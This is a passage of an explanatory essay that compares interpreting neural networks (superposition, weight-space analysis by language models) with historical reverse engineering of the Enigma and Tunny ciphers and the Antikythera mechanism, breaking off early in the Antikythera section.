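# What reverse engineering of chips, ciphers and ancient mechanisms teaches about interpreting neural networks

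## Reverse engineering and the comparison with neural networks

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing artifact works, or how its makers built it, without their design documents. People do it to software whose authors left long ago, machine parts that nobody produces any more and chips that a buyer has reason to distrust. The usual definition goes back to a 1990 taxonomy. According to *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*, a committee of software engineers drew up the taxonomy because conference papers and vendors were using the same few terms in conflicting ways. In *Reverse engineering*, the engineers' association IEEE says the analyst's job is "identifying the system's components and their interrelationships" and then describing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. *Un-building blocks*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School,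 defines the term more broadly, to include finding out what a human-made system is for and how people made it.

An analyst can lack three things: the artifact's structure, its exact settings, and the meaning of its parts. The structure is which parts it has and how they connect. The settings are the values that can differ between two machines of identical build. The meaning of a part is what it contributes to the whole. A wartime codebreaker might know the wiring of a cipher machine but not that day's key. An engineer who photographs a chip layer by layer can end up with a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates or transistors and the connections between them, but not their names or purposes. Researchers who hold a neural network on their own computers have its full structure and exact settings, but lack the meaning of its parts.

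### What a neural network is, and what its weights leave open

A neural network does arithmetic in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A common function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how many neurons are in each, and how they are connected.

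Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights a little to reduce it. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects, though no programmer wrote a rule for either. A network fits the older definitions badly because the people who make it design only the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

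A network's weights and architecture together determine what it will do with every possible input, and Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asks why interpreting it is still hard work. Part of the answer is that running the network on one input doesn't show what it will do with the next. Another part is that the individual numbers can be arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some layers one can apply a random invertible transformation to the activations and undo it in the weights that follow. This changes all the numbers in that layer but not the network's behavior.

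Experiments in November 2026 tested how much can be learned about a neural network from its weights alone. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, without any tools, and it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reproduced that kind of result and then examined what Astra was getting from the weights. Each first-layer weight in these networks belongs to a particular square of the board and a particular kind of object, so a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of that layer. When they trained a new network on Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it got wrong how the game works, describing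 the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and whacking as an action the player avoids.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, showed more clearly that finding structure in a network differs from knowing what it means. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and in its last layer the model found a real pattern that divides the four vehicle outputs from the six animal ones. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which leaves the computation unchanged. The model found the vehicle group again at its new positions but named its members according to the standard CIFAR-10 order, so it got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57%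 accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

These were mostly single runs by one model working without software, so they are weak evidence of what a person with good tools could do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) let the same model use code to study the middle layers of three small text-predicting networks, and the split persisted. In all 15 runs, its answer included the component that copies earlier text. When asked what language the network had learned from, it answered English every time, although one network had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters.

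### Olah's comparison with a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Anthropic researcher Chris Olah proposed taking the phrase "reverse engineering" seriously. He compared interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Programmers write source code, in which variables can have helpful names and comments can explain tricky steps. A compiler turns that code into a binary, a long run of machine instructions, and an analyst who has only the binary generally gets neither names nor comments.

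| Ordinary computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Weights (in his term, network parameters) |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

A neural network architecture will run any set of weights of the right size, just as a processor will run any binary written for it. A weight resembles an instruction because it determines how an earlier activation affects a later one.

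Olah wanted the comparison to suggest a way to understand a network without checking every possible input. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels would have 2^784 possible inputs, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, which is far too many to go through. Yet the digit reader that Goworek and colleagues trained, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs, has just 26,506 weights and biases, and it gets 96.7% of test images right. Olah argues that programmers face the same problem with ordinary software and manage because they read the code, whose length does not explode with the number of inputs, instead of trying every input. The weights are likewise a finite description of what the network does on every input.

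Olah argues that even realistic inputs, though far fewer than all possible inputs, vary in too many ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. He was once invested in the approach of considering only realistic inputs. Other researchers avoid the problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by asking only how a network behaves on inputs close to one example.

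The existence of a finite description does not guarantee that a person can follow it, and Olah includes that condition in his argument ("if we can somehow understand them"). Analysts of a compiled program have reason for confidence because somebody once understood the source code, and they are recovering a human design that the compiler obscured. Training starts from no such design, so it is an open question how much there is to recover. Olah also expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard procedure to follow.

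Goworek and colleagues came close to testing the point, because Astra can also write a network's weights directly, without training. Its network for Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, is almost literally a compiled program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer are used. Two AI models, which could analyse the weights with code but not run the network, each translated it into a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both models also interpreted the network in the same way, with two neurons tracking the ball's direction, four predicting the column where it will land, and the second layer moving the paddle there. No interpretation of the trained networks was as complete. The comparison is imperfect, since Astra read those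 without tools. Still, the result is what one would expect if the analogy with a compiled program fits best when a network's weights are written directly rather than learned.

### Features and superposition

Olah observes that a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight connects two activations, and it is meaningless until the analyst knows what those activations represent. For this reason he calls finding the network's variables arguably "the central task" of the field, ahead of dividing the network into modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but much easier than one whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables at all.

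Someone reverse engineering software has to divide memory into variables before working out what each one means. Most bytes hold one thing, partly because processors work on whole bytes, so the divisions are usually easy to find. In neural networks, individual neurons sometimes provide similar divisions. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to represent single properties, and researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves or to cars. However, many other neurons respond to several unrelated things.

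The network's counterpart of a variable is therefore more often a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (a particular pattern across many neurons). This is only a working definition. Olah finds it too human-centred, since a network may represent properties for which people have no concept. He considers alternatives, such as any property to which a network would dedicate a neuron if it had enough of them. He rejects the loosest definition, any function of the input, because it would make "car or cat" as good a feature as "car". In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues reported that there was still no satisfying formal definition.

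Directions matter because a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they demonstrated it in toy networks that compress a list of features x into a smaller layer, h = Wx, and then estimate the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. For example, two neurons can carry features A (a dog in the picture), B (a bicycle) and C (some writing) if A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87), C has (−0.5, −0.87), and the bias b is zero. The network reads a feature back by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the products, and applying ReLU.

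| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sums for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference in the other features' outputs is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of pictures, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of pictures, compared with 50% if each appears in half of them.

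An analyst who sees only the neurons would find that neuron 1 reacts to dogs, bicycles and writing, and that a reading of −0.5 could mean either bicycles or writing. Each of the three directions represents only one feature, but the analyst has to discover that there are three and where they point, which is the purpose of methods such as sparse dictionary learning. A neuron with mixed responses does not prove superposition, which requires more features than neurons. Two features laid diagonally across two neurons would also produce mixed responses. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas and gives a sense of how common mixed neurons are. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with about 307,000 neurons, short explanations generated by the later GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in only 5,203 neurons. Superposition is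 the leading explanation for mixed neurons in large networks, but it remains a hypothesis there.

### Four questions to ask of every case

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking an object into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals, whether the object is an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. This description leaves out what the analyst starts with, which differs enormously between a corroded mechanism and a file of weights. Four questions make such cases comparable: what could the analyst observe, what did they already know, how did they find the parts, and how did anyone check the answer?

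Observation includes experiments. Some analysts have only photographs or intercepted messages, while others can run the artifact at will, or remove a part and see what changes (an ablation). Prior knowledge needs a separate question because it can be mistaken for analysis. Claude's first answer about the CIFAR-10 network was correct, but only Ahmed's renumbering showed how much of Claude's interpretation came from remembering the dataset. There is nothing wrong with adding outside knowledge of the field to what can be learned from the artifact, but IEEE calls this design recovery and distinguishes it from reverse engineering proper.

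The Breakout network that Astra wrote had only six working neurons in its first layer, each with an identifiable job. The parts of a network with superposition are harder to find. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, most research so far covers only parts of the goal of reverse engineering a whole network, and researchers disagree about whether that goal is necessary.

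The cases differ most in how a reconstruction can be checked. A codebreaker can test one by seeing whether it turns intercepted messages into readable text. The two Breakout translations had to match the network move for move, and they could be compared with Astra's own account of its design. An ordinary trained network comes with no such account. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, so two researchers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether they have explained it.

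## How codebreakers reconstructed Enigma and Tunny from messages

Two groups of codebreakers worked out the internal structure of German cipher machines they had never seen. In Warsaw, around the end of 1932, the mathematician Marian Rejewski recovered the wiring of the German army's Enigma. Nine years later, John Tiltman, William Tutte and their colleagues at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, reconstructed a different kind of machine, which they named Tunny. Both groups worked mostly from intercepted radio messages, and they could test their reconstructions by reading messages they had not used to produce them.

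### Enigma's wiring and its keys

Enigma had the size and look of a portable typewriter, with 26 small lamps where the typebars would be. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a chain of parts and lit the lamp marked with the cipher letter. The current first passed through a plugboard, which swapped six pairs of letters and left the other fourteen unchanged. It then passed through a fixed entry drum to three rotating drums. Each rotating drum had 26 contacts on each face, and wires connected the two faces in an irregular order. At the far end, a reflector, which joined its 26 contacts in pairs, sent the current back through the same parts by a different path.

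The right-hand drum turned one twenty-sixth of a circle at every keystroke, so pressing the same key twice usually lit two different lamps. The other two drums turned much less often. The reflector joined contacts in pairs, so encipherment at any one position worked in both directions. If pressing t lit z, pressing z at the same position lit t. A receiving operator could therefore decipher a message by typing the cipher letters into a machine with the same settings.

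In *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski distinguishes the machine's wiring from its daily key. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to wire a single rotating drum, but all the German army's machines had the same wiring so that any unit could communicate with any other. The daily key, which operators read from a printed table, consisted of the order and starting positions of the drums, the plugboard connections and a few other settings.

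The Polish Cipher Bureau knew Enigma's general design because it had bought a commercial model, but it did not know how the German army had wired its version. German stations began sending Enigma messages in July 1928, and the Bureau's first attempt to break them failed. When Rejewski took over in the autumn of 1932, he had the commercial machine and several dozen army messages a day.

### What the doubled message settings gave away

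If every message had started from the same drum position, the first letters of all the day's messages would have formed one simple substitution cipher, the second letters another, and so on. To prevent this, each operator chose a three-letter starting position for each message. He told the receiver his choice by setting his drums to the position prescribed for the day, typing the three letters twice in case radio noise spoiled some, and sending the six cipher letters at the head of the message. Casselman (2009), in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, calls the repetition "a fatal error".

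Let A to F stand for the six encipherments. Each is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the alphabet, and was the same for every operator on a given day. Rejewski could not see which letters an operator had typed, but he knew that the first and fourth cipher letters came from the same typed letter. Suppose a message has d in first place and v in fourth. A turns the unknown letter into d and, since Enigma works in both directions, also turns d back into the unknown letter. D turns the unknown letter into v. Applying A and then D, written as the product AD, therefore takes d to v, whatever the unknown letter was.

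Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three message openings as an example: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. From their first and fourth letters, AD takes d to v, v to p and p to f. With about 80 messages from one day he could usually follow every letter until its chain returned to the start. In his example the whole product is

AD = (d v p f k x g z y o) (t e i j m u n q l h) (b c) (r w) (a) (s)

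Each bracket is a cycle in which every letter maps to the next and the last maps to the first. He found BE in the same way from the second and fifth letters of the openings, and CF from the third and sixth.

The cycles in AD come in pairs of equal length, here ten, two and one. Rejewski proved that this always happens when both permutations only swap letters in pairs, as Enigma's did. Casselman illustrates the theorem with an eight-letter alphabet. One permutation, S, swaps a with h, b with c, d with e, and f with g. The other, T, swaps a with d, b with f, c with e, and g with h.

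| Letter | After S | After S and then T |
|---|---|---|
| a | h | g |
| g | f | b |
| b | c | e |
| e | d | a |
| h | a | d |
| d | e | c |
| c | b | f |
| f | g | h |

The product ST is therefore (a g b e)(h d c f), two cycles of four. To recover S, a codebreaker can write the first cycle as a g b e and the second beneath it in reverse order, as h f c d. The columns then give the swaps in S, which are a–h, g–f, b–c and e–d. But someone with only the product doesn't know how far to slide the lower row, and each of its four possible positions gives a different S and T with the same product. One known swap, such as a with h, is enough to identify the right position.

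In Rejewski's example from a real day, there were 20 ways to split AD, 27 to split BE and 13 to split CF, for a total of 7,020 combinations. He narrowed these to one by guessing that some operators had lazily chosen settings such as aaa. In AD, a and s are the two single-letter cycles, so aaa would have to be enciphered with s in first and fourth place. In BE, a belongs to a cycle of three letters, so the second cipher letter would have to come from the other cycle of three. That excludes sug snf and sjm spo, whose second letters are in cycles of nine, but syx scw fits.

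*The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, signed F.L.C. and dated March 2005, works step by step through the remaining guesses for the same day. Each guess fixes the position of one or more pairs of cycles.

| Opening | Times intercepted | Guessed setting | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| syx scw | 5 | aaa | 180 |
| sjm spo | 3 | abc | 20 |
| rjl wpx | 4 | bbb | 10 |
| ldr hde | 2 | kkk | 1 |

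Once Rejewski assumed that one message setting was aaa, a great many others turned out to be sequences like bbb and ccc, which would be very unlikely if the assumption were wrong. He thought that people cannot choose perfectly at random because they have memories, and that finding the resulting patterns was part of a cryptologist's job. When the Germans later banned settings of three identical letters, operators began to avoid even two identical letters, and Rejewski found that this habit was also enough to work out the settings.

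### Six equations and four unknowns

Rejewski now knew each of the permutations A to F, without knowing anything about the wiring that produced them. From the general design he knew the path of the current, so he could write each permutation as a chain of parts. For the first keystroke the chain is

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

The equation runs from left to right, and ⁻¹ means that the current goes through a part in the opposite direction. P is a shift of one letter along the alphabet, which accounts for the turning of the right-hand drum. P N P⁻¹ means moving one place along, going through the drum's wiring, and moving one place back. The equation for B has P² and P⁻² in place of P and P⁻¹, and so on up to P⁶ and P⁻⁶ for F.

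| Symbol | Part of the machine | How Rejewski dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| S | Plugboard | Read it from stolen German key tables |
| H | Entry drum | Guessed it |
| N | Right-hand drum | Solved for it |
| Q | Middle drum, left drum and reflector together | Eliminated it from the equations |

Treating three parts as one unknown, Q, works as long as the middle and left drums stay still during the six keystrokes, as they usually did. The six equations then have four unknown permutations. Rejewski wrote that he did not know whether the equations could be solved without more data, even when the entry drum was known and only three unknowns remained.

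The extra data came from French intelligence, which in December 1932 gave the Poles the Enigma key tables for September and October of that year, including each day's plugboard connections. The French source was Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a spy in the German cipher service. Knowing S and making an assumption about H, Rejewski could remove both from the ends of every equation, along with the outermost shifts. This reduced A to U = N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹, B to V = N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹, and the other four to W, X, Y and Z, which follow the same pattern.

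He then multiplied neighbouring expressions. Both UV and VW contain the block Q P⁻¹ Q P, and substituting one product into the other removes it:

VW = (N P N⁻¹)⁻¹ (UV) (N P N⁻¹)

Now the only unknown is N. The equation means that VW is the same permutation as UV with its letters renamed, and that N P N⁻¹ gives the new names. Renaming letters cannot change the lengths of cycles, so UV and VW must have cycles of the same lengths. The same holds for WX, XY and YZ.

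In the worked example, UV, VW and WX each consist of two cycles of thirteen letters. Writing VW beneath UV in every way that keeps the cycles in order gives one list of possible renamings, and writing WX beneath VW gives another. According to *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, the two lists share only one renaming, which takes a to y, y to u, u to r and so on through all 26 letters. This chain is the ordinary alphabet with each letter changed by the drum's wiring, so lining the two up gives the wiring: a goes to a, y to b, u to c, r to d and so on.

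The alphabet can start at any of the 26 places in the chain, so the equations have 26 solutions for N. These solutions differ only in how far one face of the drum has turned relative to the other. The equations give no basis for choosing among them, and Rejewski left the choice until later.

### The stolen tables, the lucky dates and the alphabetical guess

The method failed at first. In the commercial machine, the entry drum connected the keys in the order of the German keyboard, which begins QWERTZU. The army machine's keyboard had the same layout, so Rejewski assumed that its entry drum used the same order. The cycle lengths of the products UV, VW and the rest then differed from one product to the next, but the theory requires them to match. He knew from the mismatch that something was wrong, but not which assumption to drop. Suspecting that the middle drum had turned, he repeated the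 whole calculation on messages from other days, without success, and the Bureau again considered giving up.

Late in December 1932 or early in 1933, Rejewski guessed that the army had wired the entry drum alphabetically. In that case H, the permutation for the entry drum, changed nothing and dropped out of the equations. The first test worked, and the numbers for drum N began to flow from his pencil "as if under a magic spell". Rejewski remarks that buying the commercial machine, which should have made the task easier, had greatly impeded it. He had learned the layout of the parts from it, but had wrongly assumed that the army's entry drum was wired the same way. Claude made a similar mistake in Ahmed's experiment, when it identified renumbered image classes by their standard order.

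British codebreakers had been stuck on the same problem. When they met the Poles in July 1939, Dillwyn Knox, their Enigma specialist, first asked how the entry drum was connected. BBC's *How Poles cracked Nazi Enigma secret* describes him as in a sour mood at the start, and his niece later wrote that he was furious to learn how simple the answer was. Virtual Bletchley Park calls Rejewski's guess an inspired leap of imagination and says he had no way of finding out the order. That was true at the time, but Rejewski adds that a way to deduce it turned up later. The guess saved time on a problem that could be solved by deduction, and it was easy to test because a wrong answer produced cycles of the wrong lengths.

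Rejewski was also lucky that the tables covered September and October, which fall in different quarters. The Germans changed the order of the drums once a quarter, so each month had a different drum in the right-hand position, and he could use the same method to find the wiring of both. The third drum and the reflector were then fairly easy to work out. He settled the remaining details, including how the faces of each drum lined up, using a German instruction manual that had come with the tables. It printed a sample message with its actual encipherment under a stated key, whereas later editions used made-up examples.

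It is harder to say whether Rejewski could have managed without the spy. He would have had to find two days with the same drum setting but different plugboards. The drums had 105,456 possible settings, and he calculated that such a pair should turn up within several hundred days. He would have recognized it by its matching cycle lengths, although days with different settings can match too. Even then, he would have faced a long calculation with many cases to check. *Factoring for the Plugboard* (Lawrence, 2005) examined whether the plan was feasible, and later accounts credit Lawrence with estimating that it would have taken four years to have a reasonable chance of success. Rejewski called the method imperfect and laborious, doubted that his director would have had the patience to fund it, and concluded that the intelligence material had been decisive.

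The reconstruction passed its first tests, which used the stolen keys and messages from September and October 1932. A factory under the Bureau's control then built copies of the army machine, and Rejewski and his colleagues Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki developed ways to find each day's key themselves. Over two weeks in early 1938, the Bureau deciphered about 75% of the Enigma material it had intercepted.

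Knowing the mechanism also let the Poles experiment on it. They built the cyclometer, a device with two sets of drums, whose lamps showed the cycle lengths produced by any drum setting. The plugboard changes which letters are in a cycle but not how long the cycle is, so they could ignore it and catalogue all 105,456 drum settings. The catalogue took more than a year, alongside their other work. Finding a daily key then took ten or fifteen minutes, until the Germans introduced a new reflector in November 1937 and the Poles had to start the catalogue again.

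### Tunny and the message sent twice

Tunny was the Lorenz SZ 40, a teleprinter attachment that the German army used for communication at the highest level. This time the codebreakers had no commercial model to learn from and, according to Tiltman in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, no previous experience with ciphers of this type.

A teleprinter represents each letter by five symbols, each a dot or a cross. For example, A is x x • • • and E is x • • • •. Tunny produced a stream of key letters and added one to each letter of the message, symbol by symbol. Two equal symbols add up to a dot, and two different ones add up to a cross. Adding the same key letter again restores the original letter, so the receiving machine only had to produce the same key stream to decrypt the message.

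The codebreakers worked out much of this from early mistakes and careless habits. In some messages of 22 July 1941, the crosses in the first of the five places had failed to print, so Heinrich appeared as H/INRICH and Theodor as TH/O3OR. An E without its first cross is five dots, so the sign / had to stand for five dots. Comparisons like this helped Tiltman match all 32 signs to their patterns. Each message also began with twelve letters, which suggested that the machine had twelve wheels and that each letter gave the starting position of one wheel. Operators chose these letters themselves and sometimes used words, such as Grafzeppelin.

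Occasionally two messages had the same twelve-letter indicator, which meant that the operator had used the same key stream twice. Adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key.

| | Letter | Five symbols |
|---|---|---|
| First message | A | x x • • • |
| Second message | E | x • • • • |
| Key, the same for both | B | x • • x x |
| First cipher text | G | • x • x x |
| Second cipher text | O | • • • x x |
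| Sum of the two cipher letters | | • x • • • |
| Sum of the two message letters | | • x • • • |

The last two rows are the same, so the codebreaker knows the sum of the two messages without knowing the key. If he guesses that the first message has an A here, the second must have an E. He tries a likely word at one position after another until the letters it implies for the other message also look like language. In an English example Tutte made up for *FISH and I*, trying LONDON in one message gives IMPENE in the other. This suggests "impenetrability", whose remaining nine letters give nine more letters of the first message. Once both messages are readable, adding one of them to its cipher text gives the key.

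On 30 August 1941 the British intercepted two very long messages from Vienna to Athens, both headed HQIBPEXEZMUG. According to Crypto Museum's *Lorenz SZ-40/42*, the receiving station had reported that the first message had not arrived, so the operator in Vienna typed it again with the same settings. He used different spacing and punctuation the second time, which made the second version about 500 symbols longer or shorter than the first. The codebreakers needed these differences as well as the repetition, because an exact copy would have produced the same cipher text and they would have learned nothing from it.

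Tiltman worked through the pair by hand in about ten days. Because the two versions had nearly the same content, each helped him read the other. Until he reached the end of the shorter message, he could not tell which plain text belonged to which cipher text, and the two possibilities gave different keys. Matching them correctly gave him 3,976 consecutive letters of key, produced by the machine alone.

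### Repeats at a distance of 574

The Research Section at Bletchley Park then tried to work out what kind of machine could have produced this key. It made no progress for about three months by Tutte's recollection, or about four by Tiltman's. The section's researchers studied the first symbols of all the key letters as one stream, the second symbols as another, and so on. They looked for a pattern that repeated at regular intervals, as the output of a single turning wheel would, but found no obvious one.

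The structure they found later explains why. Each stream was the sum of the patterns on two wheels. One, which Tutte called a chi-wheel, moved forward one place with every letter. The other, a psi-wheel, sometimes stayed where it was. The chi-wheel alone would have produced a regular repetition, but the psi-wheel's irregular movement disguised it.

The head of the section gave Tutte, a young recruit, a copy of the key to see what he could do with it. At a codebreaking course in London, Tutte had learned to write out a text in rows of a fixed length and look for patterns that recurred directly beneath each other. To choose a length, he used the twelve letters that opened each message. The first eleven seemed to have 25 possible values each, and the last only 23. He multiplied 23 by 25 to get 575. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy", so he wrote out the first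 stream in seven rows of that length.

He found no more vertical repeats than chance would produce, but many along a diagonal. In rows of 575, symbols 574 places apart are in neighbouring rows, one column out of line, so a pattern that recurs every 574 places slants across the page. He rewrote the stream in rows of 574 and found plenty of repeated patterns five or six symbols long. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he tried rows of 41, and the result was better still. The first stream contained the pattern of a wheel with 41 positions.

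The repeats survived because the psi-wheel often stood still, or moved between positions that had the same symbol. Suppose five successive symbols on the chi-wheel are x • • x •. The key shows the same pattern if the psi-wheel adds a dot to all five, while adding a cross to all five swaps every symbol, giving • x x • x. Such stretches were common because the Germans had given the psi-wheels patterns with too many runs of three or more identical symbols, and the wheels' pauses made those runs longer.

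Tutte thought the Germans would have got away with either mistake alone, the poor patterns or the long message sent twice. He also pointed out that his reasoning would have succeeded without the lucky diagonal. The wheel behind the fifth stream had 23 positions, and 23 divides 575, so the vertical repeats would have appeared there if he had gone on to try that stream. He supposed that people would then have credited him with pure analysis, instead of thinking he had had undeserved luck.

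The rest of the section then joined in and separated the other four streams. By January 1942 they had the complete design.

| Wheels | Number of positions | When they move |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi-wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One place after every letter |
| Five psi-wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together, when the smaller motor wheel shows a cross |
| Smaller motor wheel | 37 | When the larger motor wheel shows a cross |
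| Larger motor wheel | 61 | One place after every letter |

The design was convincing even before anyone used it on another message. The wheels have 501 positions in total, each holding a dot or a cross. These 501 symbols, the starting positions and the rules of movement are enough to generate the whole recovered key of nearly 20,000 symbols. A wrong design with so few adjustable parts would have had almost no chance of reproducing the key.

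The reconstructed design also worked on new traffic. The codebreakers used it on shorter pairs of messages from earlier months, and early in 1942 they began to read current messages. The method of finding the wheels was much less general than the design it had revealed. Tutte's search for repeats failed on a new pair that yielded about 1,000 letters of key, because the Germans had corrected their psi-patterns. Alan Turing soon found another way to extract the wheel patterns, which relied on the fact that all five psi-wheels move together or not at all.

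Engineers at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill built a working replica without having seen the original. Crypto Museum says the Allies captured their first machine after the D-Day landings in 1944. Tiltman describes a later model, the SZ 42B, that investigators found at Salzburg in a German field marshal's communications train immediately after Germany surrendered in 1945. Two officers brought it back to Bletchley Park. Tiltman doesn't say it was the first, so both accounts may be right. By either date, the British had been reading messages from the machine for more than two years.

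### From dependence on mistakes to statistics

At first the British could read only messages whose operators had been careless. This became a more serious problem in late 1942 or in 1943, because the Germans stopped sending the twelve letters that had revealed information about the wheel positions. Tutte responded with a statistical method, which was possible only because he knew how the wheels moved.

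Tutte looked at whether each symbol in a stream was the same as the next one, writing a dot for "same" and a cross for "different". A psi-wheel that stays still always gives a dot. Since all the psi-wheels stay still together, adding the first two streams of psi changes gave a dot about 70% of the time. Adding the corresponding streams for German military text gave a dot about 60% of the time. Together, these effects make the cipher text agree with the correct position of the first two chi-wheels in roughly 54% of places, compared with 50% for a wrong position. Tutte put the figure at up to 55% in favourable cases. This small excess is still visible in a long message, but finding it means comparing 41 × 31 = 1,271 positions. That was far too slow to do by hand for every message, and the machines that Post Office engineers built for it led to Colossus, an early electronic computer.

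Understanding how a machine worked did not always enable codebreakers to read its messages. The German air force used another teleprinter cipher, which the British called Sturgeon. Tutte says the British found out how it worked but could not think of a way to use that knowledge to read its traffic. He adds that they were concentrating their limited resources on the army's machine, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to the cipher itself.

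### What the codebreakers knew, and what they could do

Rejewski began with a nearly complete description of Enigma and had to work out the wiring. He could write equations because he already knew how the parts were arranged. The British knew that Tunny added a key and suspected that it had twelve wheels, but they did not know how its parts were arranged. Tutte had to look for regularities before he could say what the parts were. Someone looking for the features of a network is closer to Tutte's position, because that person does not know in advance how many features there are. Tutte's search for repeats was also less reliable than Rejewski's algebra, since it failed on the next key.

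The messages left some details of both machines undetermined. Rejewski's equations allowed 26 versions of each drum he solved for. For Tunny, reversing every dot and cross on both the chi-wheels and the psi-wheels leaves the key unchanged, so nobody could have used the key alone to tell the two versions apart. Codebreakers could still read messages despite these ambiguities. Neural networks have a much larger ambiguity of the same sort, because the random transformations that Elhage and colleagues describe leave a network's behaviour unchanged.

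The codebreakers could not choose their evidence. Rejewski needed enough operators to type aaa on the same day, a day when the middle drum stayed still, and stolen tables that happened to cover two quarters. Tiltman needed an operator in Vienna to retype 4,000 letters with small changes and without resetting the wheels. An analyst with a network's weights does not depend on such luck. She can run ablations, and she can run the network on two sentences that differ by one word, record every activation, and repeat this as often as she likes.

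An analyst studying a neural network can inspect the whole mechanism, whereas the codebreakers had to work out theirs from its output. But they had one large advantage, which was knowing that the machine enciphered messages and that a correct solution would therefore produce readable text. The Poles came closest to the analyst's level of access after they built copies of Enigma, when they ran through all 105,456 drum settings and recorded the result of each. Even a small network that reads handwritten digits has far too many possible inputs to catalogue this way, so an analyst who can run any experiment still has to choose which ones to run.

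## How the Antikythera mechanism was reconstructed

The Antikythera mechanism is an astronomical calculator from ancient Greece. The codebreakers had a machine's output and had to work out its parts, but researchers who study the mechanism have only some of its parts, corroded and broken, and no output. Its user turned a handle on the side, and bronze gears moved pointers on dials at the front and back. The front showed where the Sun and Moon stood in the zodiac, the band of constellations through which they appear to move. One large dial at the back was a calendar, and the other showed the months in which eclipses could occur. Researchers largely agree on how the surviving gears worked but still disagree about the front, where most of the machinery is missing.

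### What survives

In 1900, sponge divers sheltering from a storm found the wreck of a merchant ship off the island of Antikythera. According to *The Cosmos in the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth and Jones, 2012), the ship sank within a few years after 70 BC, carrying sculpture and glassware. Pieces of the mechanism lay among unsorted bronze in the Athens museum until somebody noticed them in 1902.

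There are now 82 known fragments. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) estimates that they make up a third of the original. They contain 30 corroded gears, 27 of them in the largest piece, Fragment A, and one each in Fragments B, C and D. The teeth are about 1.5 millimetres long.

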